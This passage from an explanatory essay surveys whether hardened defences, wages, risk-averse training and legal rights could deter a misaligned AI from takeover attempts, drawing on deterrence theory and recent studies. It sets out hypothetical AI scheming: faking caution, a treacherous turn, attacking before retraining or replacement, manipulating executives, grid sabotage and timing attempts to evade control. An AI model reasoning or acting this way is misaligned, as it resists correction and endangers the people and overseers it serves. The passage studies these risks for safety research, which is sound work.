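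These examples show what the defenders intended, but not that an attacker changed its mind. The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme despite Western vaccines. It never used the weapons in a large attack on the United States, but it had other reasons for restraint, including American nuclear weapons.

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley goes further in an essay in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), arguing that the policy could encourage governments and terrorists to seek biological weapons. A credible defence would need rapid detection, a public health system that can cope with a long emergency, drug companies that can adapt quickly, good coordination within government and public cooperation. COVID-19 showed that the United States lacked these. After two decades of development, its BioWatch network of sensors still raised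 false alarms and needed people to carry its filters to a laboratory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley worries that claiming to be ready with defences this weak would invite an attack, and that rival governments might mistake the preparations for weapons work.

The concern about false confidence applies strongly to AI, because an AI that estimates its odds well will not be deterred by an announcement alone and may find weaknesses that the defenders have missed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also notes that missile defence is the job of one government department, whereas biodefence depends on many agencies and on ordinary people, any of whom can fail. Hardening a country against a rogue AI would likewise depend on thousands of companies and utilities.

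Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes emphasising how hard biological weapons are to make. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, equipment and scientifically trained members, but it tried to make biological weapons from 1990 to 1995 and failed at every stage. Iraq's programme lasted two decades and produced bombs that would have destroyed most of the microbes inside them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley presents this policy as an alternative to denial, but it also relies on convincing potential attackers that they will fail.

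Yet deterrence failed in both cases, since Aum Shinrikyo and Iraq still tried, even though the task proved too difficult for them. Both apparently overestimated their chances. Better judges of their own abilities might have given up sooner, as the optimistic view expects a capable AI to do. An overconfident AI might keep trying, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

American defence specialists still see denial as only part of the answer. In *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, written after the WMD Center released *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026), DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) call denial a cornerstone but "by itself insufficient" against biological threats. They point out that legitimate research can conceal weapons work, that an attack's effects may be delayed or ambiguous, and that attribution is difficult. Delayed effects are the most serious problem for denial, because the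 defence depends on spotting an outbreak early.

### Whether dissuasion adds anything to defence

Deterrence by denial uses the same equipment as ordinary defence, so a sceptic could fairly object to claims that it is a new kind of protection. But if visible defences dissuade a system from attacking at all, that is better than having its attack fail.

A failed attack can still do damage. The AI might open a few breakers and cut power to a hospital before the relays stop the rest, and a pathogen that vaccines eventually contain will already have made people ill. Defenders also have to stop every attempt. In the five-step example, each attempt has an 8 per cent chance of success, so ten independent attempts are more likely than not to include at least one success. The AI has no chance of succeeding if the same defences dissuade it from trying at all.

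Dissuasion can also prevent attacks that the defenders would never have noticed. Suppose the AI could hide a program in a substation's computers for a year before using it. The utility might well miss the program, but if the AI expects the relays to reject the program's commands, it has little reason to plant the program. Similarly, inspectors who check a random third of all new software will miss two-thirds of the hidden programs, but an AI that considers a one-in-three risk of discovery too high will plant none.

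Aiming for dissuasion may also change what defenders do. Parthemore and Weber write that American biodefence policy has increasingly focused on helping troops to keep fighting after a biological attack. They want defences strong enough to discourage the attack. That goal is more demanding, and it requires letting adversaries know about the defences, even though disclosure could help an attacker. If visible defences turn out not to dissuade an AI, they still protect people, so the money would not be wasted, provided that defenders had not neglected other precautions because they relied on dissuasion.

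### Counting attacks that never happened

It is very hard to tell whether dissuasion is working. If a hardened grid goes a year without an attack, a rogue AI may have examined it and given up, or there may have been no rogue AI, or one that had no interest in power grids. North Korea did not launch a biological attack during the Able Response exercises, but it may never have planned one.

Even a long quiet period can be weak evidence that hardening dissuades attempts. Suppose that without hardening there is a 10 per cent chance of an attempt each year, and that hardening may or may not have cut this to 5 per cent. The chance of ten years without an attempt is 60 per cent if it did and 35 per cent if it did not, a ratio of only 1.7. It would take 56 quiet years for the ratio to reach 20, and by then both the AIs and the defences would have changed many times.

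Trager warns that a lull in terrorism can make a government complacent while a group prepares a larger attack, although groups rarely wait very long because they risk discovery. A deterrence policy may therefore be failing even when violence is low in the short term.

Comparing hardened targets with others can help, but the embassy bombings show how this can mislead. If attackers move from protected buildings to unprotected ones, the protected ones look safer even though the number of attacks is unchanged. Records of an attacker's planning are better evidence, because they may show which targets it rejected and why. Terrorists seldom leave such records where researchers can read them. The collection *Deterring Terrorism: Theory and Practice* set out to identify ways of measuring success against them.

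Researchers can give the same AI model the same opportunity thousands of times, with and without a visible defence, and count how often it makes an attempt, which they cannot do with a terrorist group or a government. But an AI that is good at judging real defences may also recognise a staged one.

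## The case that an AI must also have something to lose

Some researchers doubt that stronger defences are enough by themselves, because no realistic defence would dissuade an AI that loses nothing by failing. They think a low chance of success deters an AI only if it has a peaceful alternative worth keeping, and that people may have to provide that alternative.

*Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) makes an early version of the argument. In 2008, Steve Omohundro had argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources. Shulman replied that these drives are less threatening when an AI might defeat humanity but cannot be confident of it. A lower chance of winning reduces the AI's motive for conflict. The size of the reduction depends on what the AI expects from cooperating, from attacking successfully and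 from attacking and failing, which together set the break-even chance.

Shulman also suggested that if developers cannot make AIs reliably safe, they could build systems whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy, and commit credibly to narrowing the gap between what such a system gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

### What it would cost to outbid a rebellion

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Thornley and MacAskill turn this idea into a detailed proposal. Their example is an AI that wants to make paperclips. If it starts making them openly, its developer will soon modify it or shut it down, so rebellion is its only hope of making many. Failing would leave it about as badly off as obeying. They propose giving such an AI something to lose by paying it for its work and letting it spend the money on almost anything it likes. If it rebels and fails, it forfeits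 all future payments.

People might have to offer an AI a great deal to dissuade it from trying to take over. A risk-neutral AI would value the billionth paperclip as much as the first. If it believed it had a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, that chance would be worth half the universe to it, and people would have to offer it more than half. Even if they were willing, what they gave the AI might help it seize the rest, and it would probably not believe the offer.

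Thornley and MacAskill therefore want developers to train AIs to be risk-averse in resources. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. They recommend aiming for the utility function

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α measures how risk-averse it is. Utility starts at zero and approaches 1, but never exceeds it. With α = 0.01, $100 is worth 0.63, $400 is worth 0.98, and the whole universe is worth 1. A few hundred dollars gives this AI nearly everything it could gain from a takeover.

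Suppose again that rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and that failure leaves the AI with nothing, but that the AI sees only a 51 per cent chance that people will pay what they promise. Rebellion is worth 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. Cooperation is worth 0.51 × *u*(*x*), where *x* is the payment. Cooperation is worth more than rebellion once *u*(*x*) exceeds about 0.98, which takes a payment of about $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

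The function describes constant absolute risk aversion, so the AI's attitude to a given gamble does not change as it gets richer. Saving its wages would not make it bolder. Agents with this function that refuse each of a set of independent gambles also refuse the whole set. Under many other kinds of risk aversion, a thousand copies of an AI might each refuse a gamble alone but agree that they should all take it, because their separate wins and losses would average out.

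An AI can also be too cautious. One with α = 0.1 would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. There is more room to err on the side of too little caution. If α is only 0.000001, the AI is almost risk-neutral about sums near $1,000, but it would still prefer an offer of about $3.94 million to an even chance of taking over the universe. That is about $1,000 a day, which Thornley and MacAskill expect to be much less than a day of superintelligent work is worth.

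Risk aversion does not dissuade an AI that gets nothing for cooperating, because its break-even chance of success is still zero. It only makes a small stake count for a lot. If a risk-averse AI is certain of a salary with a present value of $800, it will rebel only if it puts its chance of success above 99.97 per cent. If it thinks the salary has only a 51 per cent chance of arriving, its break-even chance cannot exceed 51 per cent, however large the salary.

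### How hardening lowers the price

Payment raises the AI's break-even chance and hardening lowers its chance of success, so each makes the other's task easier. If *t* is the probability that the AI assigns to being paid and *q* its chance of a successful rebellion, the payment has to exceed

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{t}{t - q}\right)$$

when the prize for success is very large. The table applies this formula with α = 0.01 and *t* at 51 per cent, and compares the result with the share of the universe that a risk-neutral AI would demand at the same level of trust.

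| Chance of successful rebellion | Payment to the risk-averse AI | Share for the risk-neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $394 | 98% |
| 30% | $89 | 59% |
| 5% | $11 | 10% |
| 1% | $2 | 2% |

Suppose that blacking out the grid is the first step of an AI's plan for lasting freedom, and that isolating the control network cuts the plan's chance of success from 30 per cent to 5. The payment needed to keep a risk-averse AI from trying it then falls from $89 to $11. The payment needed for a risk-neutral AI also falls, from 10 per cent of the universe to 2 per cent, but both amounts are absurdly large.

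Hardening can also decide whether any bargain is possible. At 51 per cent trust, no sum will satisfy an AI with a 60 per cent chance of success, because it is more likely to win than to be paid. If better defences cut that chance to 45 per cent, about $214 is enough. Near this limit, a few extra points of security or trust help far more than extra money.

Paying AIs a wage keeps one of the main advantages of denial, which is that nobody has to know which AIs are dangerous. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying every running copy of a model, in case the copies do not care about one another's income. An aligned AI would probably spend its wages on things people value anyway. The developer could also offer a lump sum to any AI that reveals its own misaligned goals, whereas a relay or firewall cannot get an AI to reveal them. An AI that has already escaped is harder to reach, since somebody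 has to find it, or at least get an offer to it, before it has any wages to lose.

Thornley and MacAskill compare paying an AI that could become an enemy to a dictator giving his generals expensive wine. The generals already command troops, so the wine adds little to their ability to stage a coup and may do a lot to reduce their desire for one. The comparison is fair for a wage of 10 cents a day but weaker for $1,000 a day, because an AI could rent many servers with that much money.

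### Whether caution learned on small bets survives large ones

Developers can safely and affordably train an AI on small gambles, but not on a real opportunity to take over the world. The proposal therefore depends on caution carrying over from the small gambles to the real opportunity. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues tested this with imaginary money. They told a language model that it was an artificial agent with its own bank account and asked it to choose between gambles.

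In one question the model has $70,000 and can take either an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000. If either gamble fails, it loses everything. The expected gain is about $14,000 for the first gamble and about $679,000 for the second. An agent with α = 0.01 still takes the first, because it cares about the extra eight percentage points of safety and hardly at all about the bigger prize.

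Zhang and colleagues trained their models only on prizes of up to $100, then tested them on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose the safe option in about 2 per cent of the cases with astronomical prizes. Training on worked examples of cautious reasoning raised this to about 70 per cent, whether or not the training included questions where several options were exactly tied. Training instead on pairs of good and bad answers raised it to 52 per cent, and adjusting the model's internal activations while it ran raised it to 39 per cent. The team found similar effects in four other models.

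So caution carries over across an enormous range, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. A model that still gambles three times in ten will soon rebel if it gets many opportunities.

A second team tried training models on a description of a character instead of on gambles. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote twelve short constitutions with statements such as "I am content with enough". They trained each model to imitate a copy of itself that had the constitution in its instructions. The table gives the average rate of safe choices at medium, high and astronomical stakes, using the constitution that worked best on each model.

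| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 90.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 53.7% |

The results for the two Gemma models are the best evidence so far that developers can instil this kind of caution. But they do not show that caution spreads from small stakes to large ones, because the training questions already covered both, with topics ranging from pay rises to billion-dollar research budgets. The Qwen models improved much less under the same training, although all four models behaved cautiously when the constitution was placed in their instructions.

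The models' caution also depended on how the choice was presented, which matters because a real opportunity to escape will not arrive as a list of lettered options. Dhoot and colleagues hid the choice inside a larger piece of work, made the model act through a software tool, replaced numerical odds with words like "likely", or let it divide a budget freely. In these tests the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models acted cautiously 90 and 95 per cent of the time. Versions trained on the lettered gambles did so only 46 to 57 per cent of the time, and they often staked the whole budget when there was no list of options. On the Gemma models, however, the versions trained on gambles did as well as the character-trained versions or better.

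Character training had side effects. The trained Gemma-4-31B was too cautious on every question where an agent with α = 0.01 would find the options almost equally good. It also did worse on a separate set of bets that only an excessively cautious agent would refuse. It chose correctly 82 per cent of the time before training, and about two-thirds of the time after training under one constitution. All four models preferred immediate rewards more strongly than before. That could help or hurt deterrence, because an impatient AI cares less about the distant benefits of a takeover but also less about future wages.

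Ordinary safety training may already push models in the same direction. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. A 10 per cent rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2 to 8 per cent fall in its appetite for risk. This effect is modest compared with the extreme caution that Thornley and MacAskill want.

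These experiments cannot rule out that an AI is only pretending to be cautious, because one that already has ambitious goals and understands its training could choose cautiously until its developer trusts it. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this would defeat their plan, but they hope to instil caution before an AI is capable of it. They cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, choose cautiously between gambles.

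### Stored weights, legal rights and lawful gain

An AI could have more to lose than money. A developer could also promise to keep a misaligned model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, instead of deleting them. This would appeal to an AI that expects to be deleted whatever it does and hopes that a richer and safer society will one day run it again. Keeping the weights costs little because they need only disk space.

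The promise deters the AI only if a failed attempt would forfeit it. Suppose that success is worth 100 to the AI and that deletion is worth nothing, whether or not it has made an attempt. If being stored is worth 10 and the developer stores every model however it behaves, then making no attempt and failing are both worth 10, and the break-even chance of success remains zero. If the developer stores only models that make no attempt, the break-even chance rises to 10 per cent. But deleting a harmless archived copy just because the AI misbehaved comes close to punishment, with the moral problems that Carlsmith describes. A wage is less awkward, because an employer who stops paying someone who has stopped working is not making a threat.

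Legal rights would give AIs a larger and more durable stake. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that existing law leaves people and advanced AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. People do better by striking first if the AI is going to attack, and they still do better by disabling it if it isn't, because that removes the danger for good. The AI can reason the same way about people, so each side's best move is to disempower or destroy the other, although both would prefer to avoid the conflict.

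Their remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A commentary for LawAI, a research institute, points out that corporations and states already have such rights. Contracts would allow a long series of small exchanges that benefit both sides, so whichever side attacked would lose all the later ones. People who profit from trading with an AI also have less reason to shut it down, and in Saklakov's model an AI has more reason to attack when it expects a shutdown.

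Not every right would help. An earlier abstract of *AI Rights for Human Safety* states that a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have, would have little effect. This makes sense if the AI has goals in the world, since protection from cruelty would not help it achieve them. According to *Beyond Control*, a summary of the article on an online forum, a bare human promise to leave AIs alone is a poor basis for peace, because people could break it as soon as keeping it went against their interests. Trade gives people a continuing reason to keep their word.

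Matthew Barnett, whom Thornley and MacAskill list among the supporters of economic rights for AIs, makes a related argument in the essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He argues that an AI would lose less by getting what it wants lawfully than by using violence. An AI that wants computing power can buy it with its earnings. If it seizes a data centre instead, it may damage the machines, lose its customers and make enemies of everyone who could have traded with it. The argument applies even to an AI that is not unusually cautious, as long as it finds that fighting wastes much of what it could win. It is strongest while people still produce things the AI needs, and weaker if the AI could soon replace them all and take their property with little loss to itself.

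### Why an AI might turn down the bargain

An AI with alien goals may put almost no value on what people can offer. A risk-neutral paperclip maker could buy a few paperclips with $394, but it could make more than anyone could count if it controlled the universe. Even a wage of a million dollars a day would barely change the chance of success at which a takeover becomes worth trying. Offers of rights or of storing its weights would do little more if the AI's goals require most of the universe or require people to be out of the way.

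Thornley and MacAskill answer that training can change how such an AI values paperclips. If it values them in a risk-neutral way, knows how many each dollar buys and acts on that knowledge, it will be risk-neutral about money. An AI that has really become cautious about money must therefore have changed in at least one of these ways. They think its values are most likely to have changed, because an irrational or badly misinformed AI would do poorly in the rest of its training. The argument is sound for an AI with a single consistent set of values. But a model could instead learn to be cautious about things that look like bets without treating an escape as one. The effects of changing the question's format suggest this is a real possibility.

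Another worry is that a cautious AI would want to take over because people are unpredictable and could wreck its plans. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that could make 1,000 paperclips if it rebelled successfully, but would otherwise be uncertain how many paperclips the world will contain. However great that uncertainty is, the payment needed to persuade the AI not to rebel rises only from 392.95 paperclips' worth to 393.18. A failed rebellion would leave the AI facing the same uncertainty, so rebelling is a poor way for it to avoid risk unless success is very likely. Greenblatt, another critic, objects that such an AI may only delay its attempt.

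Distrust is a more practical obstacle, since no payment can raise the break-even chance above the AI's confidence that it will be paid. Developers control almost everything an AI sees, and they and their users often make it fake offers in tests. The AI may also doubt that anyone will honour a promise after AI has transformed society. Thornley and MacAskill propose remedies ranging from honesty policies and dedicated payment teams to a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AIs. Small payments also help because people can make them for years, and someone who has paid 10 cents a day since the AI's first deployment is easier to believe than someone who promises half the universe.

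History also gives an AI reason to doubt human promises. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that European colonists broke treaties with Native American peoples once those peoples could no longer resist. The essay uses the example to warn people against trusting a superintelligence, but an AI could draw the same lesson about people.

The essay's main argument is that a young AI's promise to share the universe is worthless. The AI is unlikely to have anything like human honour, and nobody can punish it for breaking its word once it is superintelligent. People also cannot tell by inspecting a young AI whether its commitment will last. The essay compares the grown AI to an adult who feels no duty to keep a promise made at the age of four. It does allow that weaker AIs may keep deals.

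This is a strong objection to letting an AI grow powerful in return for a share of the proceeds later. It applies less to a daily wage, because the AI does not have to promise anything. Each day, it only has to prefer the next payment to a takeover attempt. But that preference disappears once the AI is surer of winning than of being paid, and years of prompt payment will not restore it.

Thornley and MacAskill agree that their plan would not restrain an AI that is almost certain to win. They would use it on earlier systems, which might reveal their misalignment or do safety research that helps people align later ones. Even a system that thinks it would probably win could accept the offer if it thinks payment is even more likely.

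## The case that a dissuaded AI waits, and that an early failure may be better

An AI that decides against an attempt keeps its goals and can reconsider later. If it grows more capable in the meantime, defences that made an attack on the grid look hopeless in March may look weak by December. Some critics therefore think denial only postpones an attempt until the AI is more likely to succeed. Others add that people may need to see an AI try and fail before they take the danger seriously, and that dissuading weak AIs would deprive people of that warning.

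### The treacherous turn

The best-known version of the worry that a dissuaded AI would only postpone its attack comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with hostile goals cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down or retrain it, and strikes once it is strong enough to win. Its good behaviour while weak is poor evidence that it is safe, since a friendly AI would behave the same way.

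Many people who accept this still expect some clumsy early attempts. They reason that if abilities improve gradually, AIs that might just manage a takeover will exist before AIs that certainly could, and some of the weaker ones will try and fail. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that gradual progress does not guarantee such failures. Kokotajlo separates the ability to take over the world from the abilities to deceive people and to judge whether a takeover would work. All three could improve smoothly, but if AIs learn to deceive and to judge their odds before they are able to win, they will wait until they can win, and the first attempt will succeed.

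Kokotajlo compares this to a ship whose crew is planning a mutiny. Discontent may spread steadily for weeks, but the captain does not see a series of small failed mutinies, because the sailors know to keep quiet until enough of them are ready.

The argument assumes that the AI is patient as well as good at judging its odds. An AI that knows its odds exactly will still act once they pass its break-even chance of success. If that is 20 per cent, about four in five attempts made at that point will fail. Only an AI with a lot to lose, or one that expects much better odds later, will wait until success is nearly certain. An AI that expects to lose its chance soon might act at poor odds, just as sailors who expect to be dismissed at the next port might mutiny with half the men they would like.

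AIs may also judge their odds less well than the argument assumes. If many AIs estimate their chances imperfectly, the first to act will tend to be one that has badly overestimated its own, which makes early failures more likely. An AI that plans well in general could still be bad at deciding when to wait, because its training may never have exercised that skill.

### AIs that cannot afford to wait

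Waiting is also risky for an AI with unintended goals, because developers often retrain and replace their models. The next round of training may change its goals, or the company may retire it in favour of a model with different ones. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that a model that expects to be replaced within months may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance of winning.

*A "weak" AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* considers a hypothetical model that has just finished its initial training and is still in testing. The model expects its developer to train it further, producing a near-copy with different goals. It also expects competitors to build similar systems soon, if one hasn't already. The post concludes that such a model would probably do best to attempt a takeover, even if it is very unlikely to succeed. The model might instead urge people to stop training,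 warning that the next system could kill them. That warning could well be true, even though the model would be leaving out its own reason for giving it.

*Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning* extends the argument to whole generations of models. If training gives each model somewhat random goals, no model can count on a later one to share its goals, so each should act while it can. People would then see systems at or below human level make deceitful and destructive attempts, most of which would probably fail. Even a failed attempt could be terrible, as in the post's example of a plan that goes badly and kills "only" 100,000 people.

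How long an AI should wait depends on how fast its odds are improving and how likely it is to lose its goals or position in the meantime. Suppose its chance of success is 5 per cent now and rises by five percentage points a month. If there is a 10 per cent chance each month that retraining or retirement will end its prospects, its best plan is to wait about eight months and then act, with a 45 per cent chance of success. If the monthly risk is 60 per cent, it should act immediately, despite the 5 per cent chance.

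A known deadline makes the change more abrupt, as Fabien Roger shows in *Should control down-weight negative net-sabotage-value*. In his example, each day brings a new opportunity whose chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and the AI can make only one attempt before the window closes. On the last day it should take whatever chance it has. With two days left, waiting gives it a 50 per cent chance on average, so it should act only if today's chance is better than that. The same reasoning, worked backwards, gives the threshold for any earlier day.

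| Days left, including today | The AI acts only if today's chance is above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 98% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 0% |

These odds are far too generous to the AI, but more realistic ones would not change when it acts. If hardening cuts every opportunity to a tenth of its former value, every threshold also falls to a tenth, and the AI attacks on the same day as before. The hardening makes the attack a tenth as likely to succeed but does not dissuade the AI. To make it wait, defenders would have to make today's opportunity worse relative to the ones it expects later, which is impossible on the last day because no later opportunities remain.

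### When replacement is not the end

An AI's goals may survive retraining. If an AI already behaves perfectly in training to hide its goals, it scores well whatever those goals are, so training puts no particular pressure on them to change. Nor does training preserve them, so they may drift by accident as other parts of the system change. The AI might try to steer its own training to protect them, but according to much of the writing on that idea, this would be extremely difficult.

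A dissuaded AI could have an easier route if developers let it help build the next model. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of Ord's views, gives the example of a GPT-8 that schemes while designing GPT-9 and preserves its objectives in its successor. One misaligned model could then corrupt a whole line of increasingly powerful ones. Replacing models frequently would not pressure such a system to act early.

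The AI on its rented servers is in a different position, because nobody is retraining it. But it may not be getting any stronger either, while developers keep releasing better models. Utilities can use these to find flaws in their networks, and investigators can use them to look for the AI. Its chance of blacking out the grid may therefore fall the longer it waits.

Even an AI that is certain to be replaced may prefer to do nothing if it expects to like some of what its successors would do. *A “weak” AGI* treats this as a reason for pessimism. Such an AI would rather see a later, unaligned system take over than alert people who might then solve the alignment problem.

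Roger puts numbers on a similar case. Suppose an AI values its own takeover at 1, a takeover by some future AI at 0.02 and continued human control at nothing. If it makes no attempt, a future AI is certain to take over, so its peaceful alternative is worth 0.02. If it tries and fails, people learn enough to cut the risk of a later takeover to 50 per cent, so failure is worth 0.01. Its break-even chance is therefore

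$$\frac{0.02 - 0.01}{1 - 0.01} \approx 1\%$$

The answer depends heavily on the 0.02, which measures how much the AI cares about what its successors would do with the world. The next table varies that value and keeps the rest of the example the same.

| Value the AI puts on a later AI's takeover | Break-even chance today |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything above zero |
| 0.02 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
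| 1 | 100% |

An AI whose successors will not share its goals is therefore very hard to dissuade now. Defenders would have to keep its chance of success below 1 per cent, or give it something else to lose. An AI that expects a later system to carry out its plans is very easy to dissuade, because even an attempt with good odds would put those plans at risk, but it is also more dangerous in the long run. Developers should not be very reassured if modest defences end all visible attempts, since the AIs that are easiest to dissuade include those with the best chances of succeeding later.

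Roger describes such an AI's restraint as an exchange, in which people in effect get good behaviour today by offering the AI better opportunities to attack later. Roger considers this a very large concession from a long-term point of view. That prospect does mean that simple monitoring may be enough to restrain early systems, which can do little damage and would lose those later opportunities if caught.

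Roger's example is an AI that excels at programming and has befriended some of its company's executives. It could use those friendships to push them towards something reckless. It has a 30 per cent chance of swaying one without anyone reporting it, which would raise the probability of an eventual AI takeover by 2 percentage points. But an executive is equally likely to report it, and the investigation would then lower the probability of a takeover by 3 points. On average the attempt would lower that probability by 0.3 points, so an AI that wants a takeover will not try.

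Now suppose that alignment research has gone well, and that catching this AI would teach people less than before. If a report would lower the probability of takeover by only 1 point, the attempt raises it by 0.3 points on average, so the AI goes ahead. Good news about safety can make an attempt more likely, because being caught would do less to reduce the chance of a later takeover. Roger concludes that developers may need to spend more on controlling their current models just when the outlook for later ones improves.

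### The dispute over warning shots

A warning shot is a failed or limited attempt that alerts people to the danger before a successful one. People have usually had something similar with new technologies. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* notes that people encountered weaker versions of cars and guns first, and counts the loss of warning shots among the dangers of letting AI speed up its own development.

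*Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to be cautious about resources and paying them to cooperate. In 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, suggested in response that people might instead want AIs that are willing to gamble. A takeover attempt that is very unlikely to succeed could benefit both sides, because the AI gets a chance that it values more than waiting, and people get clear evidence of misalignment, which lowers the risk from later systems. Cautious AIs might do nothing, or accept small payments, until some later AI takes over.

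Roger's figures show how much an early attempt could reduce the total risk of takeover. In them, a future AI is certain to take over if the present one makes no attempt. If the present AI makes an attempt with a chance of success just above 1 per cent, the total risk falls to about 51 per cent, counting both the attempt itself and the danger that remains if it fails.

Thornley answered that 1 per cent is a large risk to run in the near term, and that the real figure would probably be higher. Thornley treats Roger's numbers as illustrative but thinks they are roughly the right size. A risk-neutral AI will not make an attempt unless its chance of success is above the threshold. The attempt must also get quite far before the evidence is convincing, and an AI that can get that far probably had better odds to begin with. In the grid case, if the relays reject the first command, the attempt looks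 like a software fault. A week-long blackout would convince far more people, but only an AI much closer to winning could cause one.

Thornley also doubts that failed attempts would change many minds. People could say that AIs sometimes do strange things, that one company had made a mistake, or that shutting systems down would cost too much. News of an attempt might never leave the laboratory. The AI could also prepare an innocent explanation, such as that it was acting in humanity's interest. Thornley adds that if people should want near-future AIs to attempt takeovers, AI safety researchers ought to be doing radically different work.

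Whether an early attempt is better than deterrence depends on how much people would learn from its failure. Suppose the risk of a later takeover is 20 per cent. If a failed attempt would cut that to 10 per cent, the attempt lowers the overall risk as long as its chance of success is below about 11 per cent. If most people would ignore the failure, and the later risk would fall only to 19 per cent, the chance of success must be below about 1.2 per cent.

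### Buying the evidence instead

Thornley thinks people could get similar evidence from cautious AIs without running that risk. A developer could give such an AI a small sum to spend however it likes. If it bought paperclips, for example, the purchase would reveal its goals. In a later reply, Thornley suggested that everyone with access to the model could repeat the experiment. They would tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, promise that it will face no consequences, and say that they will treat any other use of the money as proof of misalignment. Cautious AIs could also sell information about security flaws or the signals that AIs use to collude, and could do research on aligning later systems.

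A reader of the newsletter from Forethought, the organisation behind the proposal, worried that powerful AIs would now rebel only when it was too late to stop them. MacAskill replied that compelling evidence from a paid AI would have a similar effect to a warning shot, without the damage.

Another reader pointed out that employers do not reward workers for confessing disloyalty, because that would encourage people to become disloyal to collect the reward. Thornley answered that the payment comes before the worker reveals anything. Suppose an employee claims to care only about the company's success, and the company gives her $10 million with no conditions. Her claim looks true if she returns the money and works as hard as before, but not if she spends it on something else.

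The experiment has two weaknesses. The result is informative only if the AI believes the offer, because an AI that suspects a trick will donate the money as instructed. And an AI that spends $100 on paperclips has shown that its goals differ from its developer's, but not that it would seize power to achieve them. An attack on a power grid would be much stronger evidence that an AI would seize power.

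Greenblatt still thought that failed attempts would be far more persuasive than complicated evidence from a deal inside a laboratory. Companies might also be reluctant to deploy models that openly accept such deals, and might retrain them until they stopped, which could select for models with more worrying motives. Caution might also make a scheming AI too wary to accept any deal. But Greenblatt's overall guess was that people should prefer risk-averse AIs to risk-neutral ones, perhaps keeping some risk-neutral ones for experiments. By the end, the two disagreed mainly about how convincing each kind of evidence would be and whether trained caution would carry over to real opportunities.

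Some warnings may come from behaviour that falls well short of a takeover attempt. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence about work by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls it "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last.

### Which AIs each criticism fits

The objections about postponement and lost warnings apply most strongly to different AIs. One kind of AI values a later AI's takeover as highly as its own. If it judges well, it will make an attempt only when that raises the total chance of a takeover, now or later. Any attempt it chose to make would therefore be bad for people on average, even counting what they would learn from a failure. They lose nothing on average by dissuading it, although it remains a threat.

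An AI that cares little about its successors may attempt a takeover even if the attempt damages the prospects of AIs in general. Better defences can then backfire by deterring that attempt. In Roger's example, when an attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, the total risk of takeover is about 51 per cent. If better defences cut that chance to 0.5 per cent, the AI no longer tries, people learn nothing, and a later takeover is certain.

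Roger does not advise weakening defences on purpose, at least in the present situation, and urges great caution about the implications of the whole argument. The argument applies only to AIs that act strategically to bring about a takeover, and only if defenders can predict what those AIs know and want. The example also assumes that disaster is otherwise certain and that one failure halves the risk. A utility that left its substations exposed to attract a weak AI would also expose them to criminals, hostile governments and stronger AIs.

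The loss of warnings is a stronger objection to paying AIs than to hardening targets. An AI with nothing to lose will make its attempt despite the defences, but they make it more likely to fail, so hardening can turn what might have been a successful attack into a warning shot. Payment gives the same AI a reason not to try. A risk-averse AI that is sure of its salary and judges its odds well would rebel only when it was almost certain to win, so its attempt would almost never serve as a warning.

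### What would make a delay valuable

Postponing an attack can reduce the danger even if the AI eventually makes one. Suppose an AI could attack now with a 40 per cent chance of success, or wait for a later opportunity with a 30 per cent chance overall. It would attack now. If stronger defences cut its present chance to 5 per cent, waiting becomes its best option, and the chance of a successful attack falls from 40 per cent to 30.

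Any further benefit depends on what happens during the delay. The later risk is the chance that the AI, or a successor with the same goals, is still free to act, multiplied by its chance of success then. If an attack would succeed 10 per cent of the time today and 40 per cent of the time next year, a year's delay lowers the risk only if the threat has less than a 25 per cent chance of surviving the year. Developers can lower that chance by finding and retraining misaligned systems, and better defences can keep an attack's chance of success from rising as high as 40 per cent.

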